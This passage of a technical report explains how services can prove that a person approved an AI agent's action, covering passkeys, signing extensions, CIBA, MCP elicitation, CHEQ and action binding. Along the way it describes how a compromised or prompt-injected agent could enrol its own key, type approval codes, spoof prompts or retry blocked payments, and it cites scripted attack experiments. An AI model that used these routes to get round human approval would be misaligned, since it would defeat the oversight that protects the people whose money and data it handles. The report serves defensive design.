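Attestation still cannot show which request the manager thought she was answering, because a touch sensor only registers a finger. W3C warns that people can be tricked into authorising a malicious request that somebody started remotely, even when the authenticator tests for presence. Attestation also depends on the manufacturer. If a certificate authority behind the attestation is compromised, W3C recommends that services remove or downgrade the keys registered under it since the compromise. A service can only do this if it has recorded which certificate came with which key.

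### What NIST means by intent

The NIST guidelines contain a rule for logins that also suits agents well. A process demonstrates *authentication intent* if the user has to respond explicitly to each request. This is meant to make it harder for malware on the user's computer to operate an authenticator without her knowledge. The authenticator itself must establish the intent, for example by waiting for someone to press a button or reinsert the key.

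This rules out having the manager touch her key at nine and letting the authenticator sign for the rest of the day without prompting her again. A glance at a phone is not enough either, because the front camera captures faces while people use their phones for other things. NIST therefore requires an explicit step, such as a tap, alongside face recognition. Similarly, a user who unlocks the phone with a fingerprint must normally present it again to activate the authenticator.

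NIST's rule requires only an intent to authenticate, which is much less than an intent to pay. A manager who presses the button because she thinks she is logging in to the payroll system satisfies it. The rule strengthens the first two claims by tying a deliberate gesture to each request, but it does not strengthen the fourth.

### Device-bound and synced passkeys

A device-bound passkey stays in the authenticator that created it, while a synced passkey can be copied to the owner's other devices, usually through a cloud account. A service can tell which kind made a signature because the authenticator data has one flag for whether the key is eligible for backup and another for whether a backup currently exists. Eligibility is permanent, so a service can refuse every synced passkey at registration.

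Syncing passkeys is a sensible convenience for ordinary logins. NIST (2024) issued a supplement on synced passkeys, and the 2025 guidelines have since replaced it with their own requirements. But syncing can weaken an approval check when an agent runs on one of the synced devices. Suppose the manager registers a passkey on her phone because the invoice agent cannot operate her phone. If the passkey then syncs to the laptop where the agent runs, the approval no longer needs the phone. The laptop should still ask for her fingerprint or PIN, but the company has lost the separation between the agent's device and the approval device.

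From 1 September, individual members of OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which gives vetted researchers more capable models for defensive work, must log in with a hardware-backed passkey or fall back to default access. Nobody can copy such a key remotely, which makes a compromised account harder to resell, according to an article on the site of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body that develops passkey standards with W3C. The requirement covers access to the models, not approval of what they do, but a company that wants an approval to come from one particular device has the same reason to require a key that exists only on that device.

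The disadvantage is that losing a device means losing its keys. W3C advises services to let users register several keys, for example one in a laptop and another in a security key kept in a drawer.

### Enrolment and recovery

A valid signature shows that a particular key was used. The manager's name comes from the bank's database, where somebody once recorded that the key was hers. If that record is wrong, every later signature made with the key will still pass every check, even though someone else, or nobody, was present.

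Attestation doesn't solve this. W3C points out that an attestation statement cannot show that the authenticator was the one the user intended, and that an attacker between the user and the service during registration could substitute another key. Later signatures resist tampering only if the registration was secure. Criminals seem to focus on registration for the same reason. The FIDO Alliance's site features a Security Boulevard article titled *Attackers Can't Steal Passkeys, So They're Enrolling Their Own*.

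If a logged-in session is enough to add a passkey, an agent working in the manager's session can add one. If the service emails recovery links, they arrive in a mailbox that the agent may be sorting. First registration and recovery must therefore take place where the agent has no access.

A company can have someone check the manager's identity in person and watch her register the key. In W3C's example for employers, the employer mails a security key that already contains a device-bound passkey and sends a temporary PIN by another route, such as a text message. The employer needs to choose that route carefully, because many laptops display their owner's text messages.

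After that, adding a key should require a signature from an existing key or the approval of a second person. Under a related W3C rule, when a key reports user verification for the first time, the service should ask for another factor of equivalent strength before relying on the report, because it has no basis yet for trusting it. Registering two keys at the outset also helps, so that losing one doesn't leave the manager dependent on whatever proof the help desk will accept.

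Cancelling a key can be much easier than replacing one. NIST requires providers to have a way to invalidate an authenticator immediately when its owner reports a loss. A false report would block some approvals for a while, but issuing a replacement key to the wrong person would let that person approve requests.

Dual control requires the company to know that its two approvers are different people, which ordinary login systems do not require. W3C acknowledges that one person may have access to several accounts. A department head who registers one key for herself and another for a vacant post could satisfy a two-person rule alone, using genuine hardware and her own finger both times. Only the person who runs enrolment could notice that she holds both keys.

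### Tempo's fingerprint approvals

*Human Authorization in Agentic Workflows* (da Silva, 2026) describes a working system that combines these parts, which the technology company Tempo uses to confirm that a person is behind an approval. Tempo was concerned that agents or malware on a laptop could act with credentials stored on the machine, and that the receiving system would treat them as a legitimate user. The company named the system Voight-Kampff, after the test in *Blade Runner* that distinguishes humans from replicants.

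The system consists of a server and a small background program on each employee's Mac. At registration, the program creates a signing key in the Secure Enclave, a separate area of the chip from which nobody can export the key. The key works only with Touch ID, Apple's fingerprint sensor. Tempo chose a setting that makes the key unusable if the set of stored fingerprints changes, so an intruder who adds a fingerprint to the laptop cannot use it to give approval. The server stores the public key under the employee's identity.

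Tempo first used the system for code review. A reviewer approves a pull request on GitHub as usual, and GitHub notifies the server. The server confirms that the notice came from GitHub and that the review applies to the latest version of the change. It then creates an approval request and pushes it to the reviewer's laptop over a connection that is already open. A Touch ID prompt shows the repository, the pull request and the commit (the exact version of the code). The reviewer checks that the prompt matches the review she just left, then touches the sensor. Her laptop sends back a signed approval, and the server updates a status check that GitHub requires before merging the change.

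Before the server accepts the signature, it checks that

- the request exists, belongs to this user, is still pending and has not expired,
- the signed message names the same request and the same decision,
- the timestamp is recent,
- the key belongs to an active device registered to this user, and
- the signature matches the stored public key.

It then writes the result to a table that allows no later changes. Each user can have only one open request at a time, so overlapping prompts don't confuse anyone about what they are approving. If GitHub sends the same notice twice, the program on the laptop merges them into one prompt.

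An agent that holds a reviewer's GitHub login can still submit a review in her name, but the change will not merge until she touches the sensor. A prompt for a review she never wrote should also alert her that something is wrong. Her touch is good evidence for the first two claims, provided the server has registered a genuine Secure Enclave key for the right employee. Da Silva does not explain how Tempo checks that the key is genuine or that it belongs to the right employee, or what happens when an employee gets a new laptop. Checking that the key is genuine may be easy for a company that sets up its own laptops.

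The evidence that the reviewer saw the action is weaker than the evidence that she was present. The prompt names the commit, but a program on the laptop supplies that text, and the reviewer's agent may be running on the same laptop. The agent cannot tamper with the fingerprint sensor, but it may be able to alter the prompt, depending on how much of the machine it controls.

Another weakness is that Tempo's signed message contains neither the commit nor a digest of the change. Its four published fields are an approval identifier, the decision, a fingerprint of the key and the time. da Silva writes that a service can get a verifiable answer on whether a user physically approved "this exact action". That is fair inside Tempo, because the server records which commit each identifier stands for. But an outside auditor can verify only that the reviewer's key approved a request with a certain identifier,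 and has to trust the server's record of what the request was for. The unchangeable table prevents later edits to that record, but it can't show that the original entry matched the prompt. Adding a digest of the commit to the signed message would fix most of this problem.

da Silva reports that Tempo now protects other actions in the same way. He gives no figures on how often reviewers decline a prompt, or on whether the system has stopped an unauthorised approval.

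### Signing more than a login

Security key manufacturers have begun to sell the same idea for all kinds of actions. Yubico released firmware 5.8 for its YubiKeys on 21 July 2026. According to press text on the FIDO Alliance's site, the firmware provides two foundations for this: a new protocol version and a preview of a signing extension.

The protocol, CTAP, governs how a browser or operating system communicates with an authenticator. The alliance published version 2.3 on 26 February 2026. According to Yubico's *CTAP 2.3*, it breaks nothing in version 2.2, and the alliance certifies all new authenticators against it. Its additions include the option to use Bluetooth as the data channel when a user starts a login by scanning a QR code, according to self issued, the blog of the standards author Michael B. Jones. That option is useful but doesn't prove anything new about a human approver.

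The signing extension matters more here. Lundberg (2024), in *Add "sign" extension*, proposed it to W3C as a way for an authenticator to sign arbitrary data with a second key, separate from the one for logins. The service first asks the authenticator to create this key. Later it sends the data, and the authenticator signs it unaltered:

*s′* = Sign(*sk′*, *m*).

Here *m* could be the payment order itself. Yubico's *Signing Extension Preview* explains that anyone with the public key can verify the signature with standard software, without a YubiKey. An auditor could learn what the key had signed without consulting a server's record, which Tempo's message does not allow.

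An ordinary passkey signature covers *a*, the authenticator data with its two flags, but the new signature *s′* does not, so *s′* alone shows neither presence nor verification. One of Lundberg's motivating uses was general-purpose signing with security keys that are "possibly unattended". A company that wants to treat *s′* as a person's approval needs separate evidence that the key signs only after a touch, such as an attested restriction in place since the key was created. An ordinary passkey signature from the same session could supply the flags, if a verifier can tell that the two signatures belong together.

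The marketing goes further. According to text on the FIDO Alliance's site, touching a YubiKey to approve an agent's database change proves that "a human consciously authorized that specific action, right now". That is the fourth claim, and a touch cannot establish it. Yubico's sales brochure *AI is Hunting your Users* makes similar promises about presence and verified identity, and also advertises that a YubiKey can authenticate agents through an older smart card standard "without an explicit need for human intervention". Both functions may be useful, but with both available, a YubiKey's signature isn't automatically a person's. The service has to determine which function made the signature and under what restrictions.

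In the same brochure, Albert Biketi, Yubico's head of products, argues more persuasively that hardware evidence of a human is of little use unless a system requires it when the action runs, and that enforcement without such evidence cannot show a person was present. Yubico presents its partnership with Delinea, an access-management company, as combining the two.

None of this is ready for general use. Yubico labels the extension early access, warns that its algorithm will change and tells developers not to use it in production. In September, *Passkey Signing* (Delitz, 2026) found that no stable browser supported it. The web standard that W3C completed in August does not include it, and *self issued* lists it as a next step.

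Signing keys also create a privacy problem that login keys avoid. A person has a different passkey for each service, but Biometric Update's *YubiKey 5.8 brings hardware-backed authorization to passkeys* points out that a signing key used with several organisations would let them recognise the same person. Yubico is previewing a technique in which a service derives many public keys for one device without access to the private keys. Yubico's *Beyond the login* claims that verifiers could confirm the hardware behind each signature but could not link the signatures to each other. Linking them is not a problem inside a company, where approvals should be traceable to a person.

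### One-time codes

Many services still ask for a six-digit code. An authenticator app usually computes it as

code = Truncate(HMAC(*K*, ⌊*t*/30⌋)) mod 10⁶,

where *K* is a secret that the app shares with the service, *t* is the time in seconds and HMAC is a digest that depends on a secret key. The function takes no gesture and no action as input. Any program that has *K* and a clock can compute the code, and any program that can read the manager's messages can copy a code that a service sends her.

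NIST accepts a typed code as a sign of authentication intent because somebody had to enter it. When an agent operates the browser, the agent may have typed the code, so the entry shows only that someone or something had access to it. NIST also classes typed codes as vulnerable to phishing because typing a code does not tie it to a particular session. A code on a phone that the agent cannot read is still some evidence that a person was present, but only because the phone is a separate device.

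### Faces and synthetic media

Face recognition seems to be the most direct proof of presence, because it checks the person. In the most common form, the user's phone compares the face and the service receives only the verification flag. NIST prefers local comparison, partly because attacks on a central system could be larger in scale. In a remote check, the user's camera sends images to a server, which compares them with a stored face and looks for signs of *liveness*, meaning that a living person is in front of the camera.

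Synthetic media threatens face checks in two ways. In a presentation attack, somebody shows the camera a photograph, a mask or a screen. In an injection attack, somebody bypasses the camera and feeds artificial video into the software. A liveness test designed for presentation attacks may do little to detect injection, which happens between the camera and the server. To counter injection, NIST recommends verifying the sensor and its device, for example through attestation. It requires the sensor or device to be authenticated when a server makes the comparison. A trustworthy face check therefore depends on attested hardware, much as a passkey does.

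The 2025 guidelines require presentation-attack detection for faces and forbid voice comparison altogether. They set a ceiling of one false match in 10,000 for ordinary impostors, who make no effort to imitate anyone. For deliberate presentation attacks, tests should show an acceptance rate below 7%. The guidelines allow ten consecutive failures before a delay sets in. If each attempt had a 7% chance and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of ten succeeded would be

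1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%.

Real attempts with the same mask are not independent, and a good product will do better than the ceiling. The figure still shows why NIST permits biometrics only together with a physical authenticator. Faces are not secret, because anyone can find a picture of a finance manager.

Better evidence on how liveness checks perform against current synthetic video is hard to find, but counts of attacks are more available. Yubico's brochure cites a 2025 IBM report in which 16% of data breaches involved attackers who used AI, and 35% of those, or between 5% and 6% of all breaches, involved deepfake impersonation. Impersonation is therefore common enough to plan for, but these figures don't show how many impostors faced a liveness check or how many passed one.

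### Personhood credentials

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a unique human being without revealing which one. An issuer checks, perhaps in person, that the applicant is real and has not received a credential before. The holder can later prove to a service that she has a valid credential without showing the credential itself. To prevent her from registering twice, her device can compute a tag

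*T* = F(*k*, service),

where *k* is a secret inside the credential and F is a function whose outputs look random. She produces the same tag whenever she returns to one service, so a second account would stand out. At another service her tag is different, and the two services cannot compare notes.

This mostly doesn't suit the invoice example, because the company needs to know that the approver was the finance manager. It could help where the system has no record of who the approvers are. For example, an online community might want to require two different people to approve an agent's change to shared records without collecting their names, and the tags would show if one person tried to approve it twice.

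A personhood credential shows that a human enrolled once. It doesn't show that she is there now, and she could lend it to someone or leave it where her agent can use it. To prove presence, it needs a device that requires a fresh gesture each time, so the same questions about flags and attestation apply. The idea is also at an early stage. Drummond Reed of the First Person Project, which works with the Linux Foundation, says in a Yubico announcement that the project's goal is a universal and private proof of personhood. He welcomes the new firmware as a step towards that goal, but his statement is a partner's endorsement of a product rather than a result.

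The table assumes honest and careful enrolment, without which none of these methods proves anything about a particular person.

| Method | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One-time code | Someone or something had the secret or could read the message | Whether a person was involved, and for which action |
| Passkey without attestation | A registered key answered a fresh challenge from the right site | Whether the presence and verification flags are true |
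| Attested device-bound passkey, presence only | Someone touched a genuine device of a known model | Who it was, what they saw and what they meant |
| Attested device-bound passkey with user verification | Someone with an enrolled fingerprint or the PIN acted | Whether several people share the device, what the person saw and what she meant |
| Synced passkey with user verification | Someone unlocked a copy of the key, if the flag is true | Which device held that copy, and whether an agent runs on it |
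| Tempo's Touch ID approval | An enrolled finger approved a numbered request on a registered Mac | Which change the number stood for, unless one trusts Tempo's server |
| Signing extension (preview) | A particular key signed exactly this data | Whether anyone touched the device, and whether they read the data |
| Remote face check with liveness | A face like the enrolled one passed the test | Injected video, and whether the person meant to approve anything |
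| Personhood credential | The holder has a credential that the issuer gave to one unique human | Who that is, and whether she is the one using it now |

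## How can a person be asked to confirm at the moment of action?

Even if a passkey works only with the finance manager's fingerprint, software has to prompt her for it at the right moment. When the invoice agent prepares the 4,800-euro transfer at eleven, the software must hold the payment, request her approval and return her answer. Developers call this step-up confirmation, an extra approval required for a risky action on top of the existing login or permission.

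### Five ways to ask

The table lists five common methods, roughly from the least to the most independent of the agent. The gateway in the last row is a trusted service between the agent and the systems it acts on. It holds the credentials, so the agent cannot act without it.

| Method | Who writes the question | Where the answer travels | What the system receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" in the agent's chat | The agent | Through the chat, where the agent can also write | The agent's word that the user agreed |
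| Prompt on the agent's machine | Trusted code outside the agent's process | From the screen to that code, on the same machine | An unsigned "yes" |
| One-time code | Often nobody, though a short text may come with the code | From the phone to wherever the user types it | Six digits |
| Push notification | An approval service, often from details that the agent's software supplied | From the phone to the approval service | The service's word that the user agreed, often as a token |
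| Signed approval on a phone or security key | The gateway, from the action it is holding | From the device to the gateway | A signature that others can check |

A "yes" in the chat is the easiest confirmation to build, but the agent may not know who sent it. Kodathala and colleagues recount a case from *Agents of Chaos* in which an agent asked for confirmation before a destructive reset. The two confirmations it received both came from the person who had requested the reset, who did not own the agent.

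A prompt on the agent's machine can work better if the model doesn't help display it. According to AWS, a setting in Amazon Bedrock Agents, a service for building agents, pauses the agent before a chosen function and passes the function's name and parameter values to the developer's application, which shows them and collects a yes or no. AWS recommends this setting where the person using the application is also the approver. How independent the prompt is depends on where that application runs. In eight of the ten agent frameworks that Kodathala and colleagues audited, the approval code runs in the agent's own process, so by definition the agent can reach it. The frameworks store the approval as an unsigned flag, which an outside auditor cannot verify.

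One-time codes are hard to place in this order, because the user may read the code on a separate phone but type it into the agent's window. In a formal model by Kodathala and colleagues, a code relayed through the agent's chat fails the independence test in the same way as a "yes" typed there.

With a push notification, the person's answer goes directly from their phone to the approval service. The agent still influences what the person is asked, because its software usually supplies the details and controls when and how often it sends a request.

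A signed approval removes most of this influence. Kodathala and colleagues built a gateway called ASU (Agent Step-Up) to test the idea. The agent sends ASU a payment request and gets back only an identifier. The manager's phone loads an approval card directly from ASU. The card describes the pending action, and her passkey signs a challenge computed from the payment. The agent never handles the card, the challenge or the signature. When the agent repeats its request with the identifier, ASU executes the payment it stored earlier.

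A security key can make the same signature, but if it has no screen, the question appears on the computer it is plugged into, which may be the agent's laptop. A phone can both show the card and sign.

### Does the second device help?

In an October 2026 study, Kodathala and colleagues tested how much the different methods help. They built nine approval modes into one gateway, so each mode differed from full ASU only in what it left out.

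| Mode | What the approver sees and does |
|---|---|
| None | Nothing, because the gateway's policy allows the action |
| Chat | Answers a question in the agent's own chat |
| Narrated card | Approves a card on another device, with text by the agent |
| Unbound approval | Uses a passkey to approve a whole session |
| One-time code | Enters a code that names no action |
| Transaction signing | Signs after seeing only the payee and amount |
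| Host confirmation | Approves a trusted card on the agent's machine, without a signature |
| Full ASU | Signs a trusted card on a phone |
| ASU without explanation | Does the same, but with the agent's own comments removed |

Five simulated approvers took the place of human participants. One compared the whole card with what the task required, which is more than any real person would do. A second read only the prominent fields and missed each kind of discrepancy with an assumed probability. The others were careless, tired or inclined to believe the agent's text. Software also simulated the phone's authenticator, so nobody touched a sensor.

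The first experiment tested 28 variants of scripted attack by a fully compromised agent in 27,108 trials, each with a fresh gateway. The researchers used a mock ledger, not the agent's account, to determine whether each attack succeeded. The second experiment used AgentDojo, a public benchmark for prompt injection whose tasks involve office work, travel, banking and the messaging service Slack. It formed 609 pairs of one ordinary task and one injected task, and replayed the tool calls for both through the gateway. The pairs draw on only 26 different injected tasks, which limits their variety.

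Full ASU and host confirmation show the same trusted card, ASU on a phone and host confirmation on the agent's machine. Attack success was identical in 137 of 140 scenario cells, each of which combines an attack with a simulated approver, and in every AgentDojo cell. The three exceptions came from an "allow similar" option that only ASU offered, not from the phone. Ticking it gave permission for later actions of the same kind. In the scenario where this mattered, the option reduced attack success from 20% to 0% with the approver who read prominent fields. With the careless approver, it raised attack success from 30% to 70%, because one tick also approved later actions.

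The experiments could hardly have found a benefit from the phone. They compromised the agent every time but never the display of the machine it ran on, so the card on that machine was always truthful. Let *h* be the probability that a hijacked agent also controls its machine's display, and *r* the probability that it controls the phone. Let *m* be the share of bad actions that the approver misses on a truthful card, and suppose she approves everything on a false one. The host prompt then lets through *h* + (1 − *h*)*m* of bad actions and the phone *r* + (1 − *r*)*m*. The phone's advantage is the difference,

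(*h* − *r*)(1 − *m*).

In the study both *h* and *r* were zero, so the advantage was zero however careful the approver was. With illustrative values of 5% for *h*, 1% for *r* and 10% for *m*, the phone would stop an extra 3.6% of bad actions. A phone that mirrors its screen to the agent's laptop has a higher *r* than one that doesn't.

The phone also produces a signature that a third party can verify, a benefit that attack success rates would not measure. Kodathala and colleagues conclude that a second device is justified when the agent's machine may be compromised or when someone may later need proof of the approval. It is unknown whether people read a card more carefully on a phone. The smaller screen could make them less careful, but the interruption of picking up another device could make them more careful.

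### Backchannel authentication

Several standards can carry a confirmation request. The oldest of them, Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA), was not designed for agents. Fernandez, Walter and colleagues (2021), in *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow*, had in mind a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer, or a shopper who pays at a till and confirms on a phone. CIBA lets software that knows who a user is ask a login server, called the provider, to contact that user on another device. For the invoice agent, the exchange would go as follows:

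1. The agent's application identifies itself to the provider and sends a request directly, without using the manager's browser. The request contains exactly one hint about who she is, such as her email address. It can also ask for a certain strength of authentication and a certain expiry time.
2. The provider checks the request and immediately returns a random identifier, with the number of seconds until the request expires.
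3. The provider contacts the manager's phone, authenticates her and asks for her decision. CIBA leaves the method to the provider.
4. The application collects the result. It can ask at intervals (*poll*), wait for a notice that the result is ready (*ping*) or have the provider deliver the result itself (*push*).
5. If she approved, the application receives an ID token, which states who authenticated, and an access token, which the payment service accepts. It may also receive a refresh token, which can obtain more access tokens later.

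A provider that uses CIBA to confirm single payments should not issue a refresh token. Otherwise, the manager's approval of one transfer could keep access open long after the transfer is finished.

The basic request describes the action poorly. Its optional binding message field is meant for a short code that appears on both devices to show the user that they are linked. That works at a bank counter, where the customer can see both screens, but not for a manager in a meeting who has only her phone. Auth0's *Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a post by a company that sells login services, uses the field for the question put to the approver. In its sample code, the agent's application writes that question.

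Rich Authorization Requests, which Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell set out in 2023 as RFC 9396, provide a better description. (RFCs are the documents in which the Internet Engineering Task Force, or IETF, publishes its standards.) The application adds a structured list of what it wants permission to do, for example:

```json
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "payment_initiation",
  "instructedAmount": {"currency": "EUR", "amount": "4800.00"},
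  "creditorName": "Example Supplies",
  "creditorAccount": {"iban": "..."}
}]
```

Each type has its own fields, and the provider must reject a type it doesn't support or fields that don't fit the type. The provider can show the manager the amount and account, and its response lists the details she granted. The payment service can then refuse a transfer that differs from them. But the details still come from the side requesting the payment. The provider can check that an account number is well formed, but it usually can't tell whether the account belongs to Example Supplies.

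The application does not receive the manager's signature over the payment details. Kodathala and colleagues point out that CIBA with rich authorization requests produces a bearer token, which works for whoever presents it. A provider can reduce the risk of someone else using the token by tying it to a key that the application holds, but the token is still the provider's statement that the manager agreed. If she later denies approving the transfer, the company has to rely on the provider's records, unless the provider also kept a passkey signature that covers the payment.

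CIBA has an optional defence against unwanted requests, but it works poorly for agents. The provider can require a *user code*, a secret that the user gives the application each time to let it contact her phone. The application must not store the code, so an agent working alone would have to interrupt the manager to ask for it before each request to her phone. Once she had typed the code into the agent's window, the agent could access it. Having the provider limit requests seems more practical.

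### The IBM, Auth0 and Yubico arrangement

IBM, Auth0 and Yubico have combined their products into a commercial system built on CIBA. Naveen Kaul of IBM Consulting co-wrote the description on Yubico's site. Agents built with IBM's watsonx software propose actions, and a policy engine lets routine ones proceed. For a high-risk action, Auth0 sends the responsible person a CIBA request with details such as "Approve $500,000 transfer to Vendor X". That person reviews the request and approves it by tapping a YubiKey.

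The division of work is sensible, because fixed policy decides when to ask and the request goes through a channel outside the agent. However, the post says the tap proves that a specific, verified person authorised the action, which is more than CIBA can deliver. The tap answers a challenge from Auth0, and the agent's application receives Auth0's token. The signature covers the 500,000 dollars only if Auth0 computes the challenge from the payment details, and an auditor can check the signature only if Auth0 keeps it. The post describes neither step. It also names no customer and gives no results, so it is evidence of what the three companies offer, but not of how well the arrangement works.

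### A token that is no longer good enough

A payment service may already have a valid token from the manager's login at nine and still want something stronger before it moves money. RFC 9470, an IETF standard from 2023, gives the service a way to refuse the token and explain what it needs:

1. The agent's application calls the payment service with the token from nine o'clock.
2. The service refuses with the error `insufficient_user_authentication`. It can state what kind of authentication it wants, how recent the login must be, or both.
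3. The application sends the manager to the login server with these requirements.
4. She authenticates, for example with her security key, and the server issues a new token that records how and when she did so.
5. The application repeats the call with the new token, and the service checks both facts.

If the service requires a login no more than 300 seconds old, it rejects the nine o'clock token at eleven and the manager has to log in again. But the new token doesn't include the 4,800 euro payment, so a different payment at two minutes past eleven will pass the same check without her being asked again. RFC 9470 by itself therefore only checks that she logged in recently. To get her agreement to a particular payment, the application has to add the payment details with RFC 9396.

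The third step usually uses a redirect in the browser, which the agent may be operating. The application could instead send a CIBA request to her phone and ask for the same kind of authentication. CIBA treats the requested kind as a preference and the provider makes the final choice, so the payment service still has to check the new token to see which kind was used.

### Questions from a tool's server

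In the standards described so far, the agent's side sends the request for confirmation to a login server. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, instead lets the tool request confirmation from the user. An MCP *client* is the application in which the agent runs, and an MCP *server* offers tools such as "pay invoice". Requesting something from the user during a tool call is called *elicitation*.

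Until July 2026, a server did this by sending a question over a connection that both sides kept open. The current version, dated 28 July, works by repeated requests, as Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026) sets out:

1. The client calls the payment tool.
2. The server replies that it needs input. It includes a question for the user and usually a sealed note to itself, the *request state*, which the client must return unchanged.
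3. The client shows the question, and the user accepts, declines or cancels.
4. The client makes the original call again, with the user's answer and the request state attached.
5. The server checks both and either completes the call or asks again.

The server no longer has to remember anything between the first call and the second, so any copy of it can handle either. In the Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement, the database company Supabase says its server works this way and could not easily support elicitation before. Supabase wants to ask users before creating a project that costs money or running a query that would delete data.

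Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026) defines two modes. In *form* mode, the client displays a simple form, which might have one yes-or-no field, and returns the answer. The server writes the question, which is better than having the agent ask it in chat. But the agent runs inside the client that displays the form and reports the answer, so the server receives "accept" with no evidence that a person chose it. The standard forbids servers from requesting passwords or payment credentials in this mode.

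In *URL* mode, the server supplies a web address. The client must show the full address, get the user's consent and open the page in a way that hides its contents from both the client and the model. "Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the link. The page sends her decision about the action to the server, which could ask for a passkey signature on that page. URL mode can therefore support the strongest method in the first table if the page's developer builds it in.

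The standard describes URL mode as out-of-band because the answer bypasses the client. Whether the answer also bypasses the agent depends on the browser. If the page opens on a laptop where the agent can move the mouse, the agent can still use the page.

URL mode also doesn't suit dual control between two people. The server must verify that the person who opens the page is the user it made the request for, so that one person doesn't complete another's request. This works when a clerk confirms her own agent's payment, but if company policy requires her manager to decide, the server has to contact the manager in some other way, such as through CIBA.

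The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard, has adopted the same two modes. *Elicitation stabilized* (Agent Client Protocol, 2026) declared them stable on 24 July. In this protocol the agent asks the question, so its form is closer to a chat confirmation than a form from an MCP server is, even though the two forms may look identical on screen.

### CHEQ

CHEQ comes closest to a standard for approving an agent's action. The name stands for Confirmation with Human in the Loop Exchange of Quotations. Rosenberg, White and Jennings (2025), in *CHEQ*, start from an agent that misunderstands a long conversation and books a business-class seat the user cannot afford. The airline's server, not the agent, should insist on confirmation:

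1. The agent asks the airline to book the flight. The airline recognises that the request comes from an agent and that its policy requires a person's approval.
2. The airline accepts the request without carrying it out. It returns three web addresses, one for a confirmation server, one for the details of the booking and one for the eventual result.
3. The user's application opens the confirmation server, where the user logs in.
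4. The confirmation server fetches the details directly from the airline. They include the operation, the flight, the date and the price, and the airline has signed them.
5. The user accepts or rejects. If she accepts, the confirmation server adds its own signature and sends the signed object back to the airline.
6. The agent checks the third address until a result appears.

The details reach the user without passing through the model, so the agent cannot misstate the price. The signed object also names the action, which neither a CIBA token nor an MCP "accept" does by default. But the second signature comes from the confirmation server, so an auditor must again rely on a service's claim that the user agreed. The draft states that it doesn't check whether the user is human and assumes that a login is enough. An agent that holds its user's login would meet that condition. A confirmation server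 could require a fresh passkey signature with user verification, which would provide both the missing evidence of a person and the user's own signature.

Recognising the agent is another weak point. The draft suggests using the application's registered identity, its network address or its service account. None of these works reliably if the agent uses a person's login on that person's computer, because the airline would mistake it for an ordinary customer and skip the confirmation.

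CHEQ can also keep information from the agent. A bank could offer a tool called "transfer funds" that takes no amount or account number. The user would enter both on the bank's own page, and the agent would learn only that the transfer went through. This is less useful if the agent is supposed to read the invoices, but it suits a customer who wants to start a transfer in conversation without revealing her account to the agent.

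CHEQ is a draft that the IETF has not adopted. Anyone may submit a draft, and drafts expire after six months. Rosenberg and colleagues last revised CHEQ in October 2025, and it expired in April 2026. The July 2025 version still left the signature format undecided. A company could copy the design, but it couldn't expect its version to work with another company's systems.

### Waiting for the answer

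The software adds almost nothing to the delay. In tests by Kodathala and colleagues, the gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to respond to a held call and 3.4 milliseconds to verify a passkey approval, excluding network time. The rest of the delay is the time the manager takes to look at her phone, which could be anywhere from ten seconds to an afternoon.

Auth0 recommends *asynchronous* authorisation, in which the agent sends its request, carries on with other tasks and performs the sensitive action only after the answer arrives. While the transfer is pending, the invoice agent can read the next invoice or prepare another payment for approval. It should not mark the first invoice as paid, tell the supplier that money is on the way or try to make the same payment through a different tool. The gateway or the bank has to block that second attempt, since a hijacked agent will ignore an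 instruction to wait. ASU merges identical retries into one pending request, so an agent checking for an answer doesn't put a second card on the manager's phone.

An agent's session can end while it waits for approval. On AgentCore Runtime, an AWS service for running agents, an agent that pauses until a reviewer replies may stop answering the platform's health checks. According to AWS, the platform ends the session if these checks go unanswered for 15 minutes. AWS advises developers to run the wait in the background, or to have a separate workflow service hold the request and resume when the approval application reports a decision.

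Every request also needs an expiry time, after which an approval must have no effect, because the facts behind the request can change. By the afternoon the supplier may have withdrawn the invoice, or a colleague may have paid it by hand. CIBA requires an expiry time. The application can suggest a value, but the provider sets it, and the example in the standard is 120 seconds. MCP recommends putting a short expiry inside the request state, which the server should check when the client returns. Two minutes suits a manager who is at her desk and expecting the question. If she is in meetings all day, most requests would expire unanswered and count as refusals, so the company might allow four hours and have the gateway check the invoice again before paying it.

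If the person doesn't respond before the request expires, the action has to fail. If silence counted as consent, the agent could complete any payment alone by asking and then waiting. A transfer would go through because a battery was flat, a notification was lost or a manager was on holiday. Silence also can't prove anything an approval is supposed to prove, because it doesn't show that anyone was there. If refusal is the default, these problems only delay the payment.

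Designers can unintentionally undermine this default. Under CIBA, a provider that notifies the application about results doesn't have to report that a request has expired, so the application must track the time itself and must never treat the absence of an error as approval. MCP separates *decline*, an explicit no, from *cancel*, which covers a closed window or a page that failed to load. The server may not carry out the action in either case. The standard suggests that a server might ask again later after a cancellation, which is reasonable once or twice. The July version removed the notice to clients that the user had finished with a page, according to the Model Context Protocol (2026) changelog, so a client can now get the outcome only by repeating its call.

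A refusal by timeout needn't be final. AWS recommends passing an unanswered request to a second reviewer or to management, and usually blocking the operation if nobody responds. The second reviewer should receive a new request with its own expiry time and meet the same conditions as the first. If the company relaxes those conditions each time someone fails to answer, repeated requests will eventually get a payment through.

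Refusal by default can do harm when delay is dangerous, for example if an agent detects a computer spreading malware at three in the morning and the manager who could approve isolating it is asleep. A company that wants the agent to act in such a case should have a person sign a mandate beforehand that names the permitted action. The agent then acts on a decision a person has made, rather than on a guess about what the manager would have said.

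## How is an approval tied to exactly one action?

European banks already face this problem with online payments. Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 requires a bank to link the payer's authentication code to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both while approving, and a change to either one makes the code invalid, so a code for paying 4,800 euros to Example Supplies can't be used to pay a different amount or another payee. Banks call this dynamic linking.

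Kodathala and colleagues propose the same rule for everything an agent does. Amount and payee describe a bank transfer fairly well, but an agent may also send an email, which has recipients, a subject, a text and attachments, or delete a folder, where only the choice of folder matters. The approval therefore has to cover everything that determines what the action will do. This property, called action binding, means that an approval is valid only for one exactly specified action. Neither a six-digit code nor a check that the manager logged in within the last five minutes provides it.

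### One way to write an action down

To compare the action that ran with the action that the manager approved, software needs a single way of writing actions down. Two programs could describe the same payment like this:

```json
{"payee": "Example Supplies", "amount": 4800.00}
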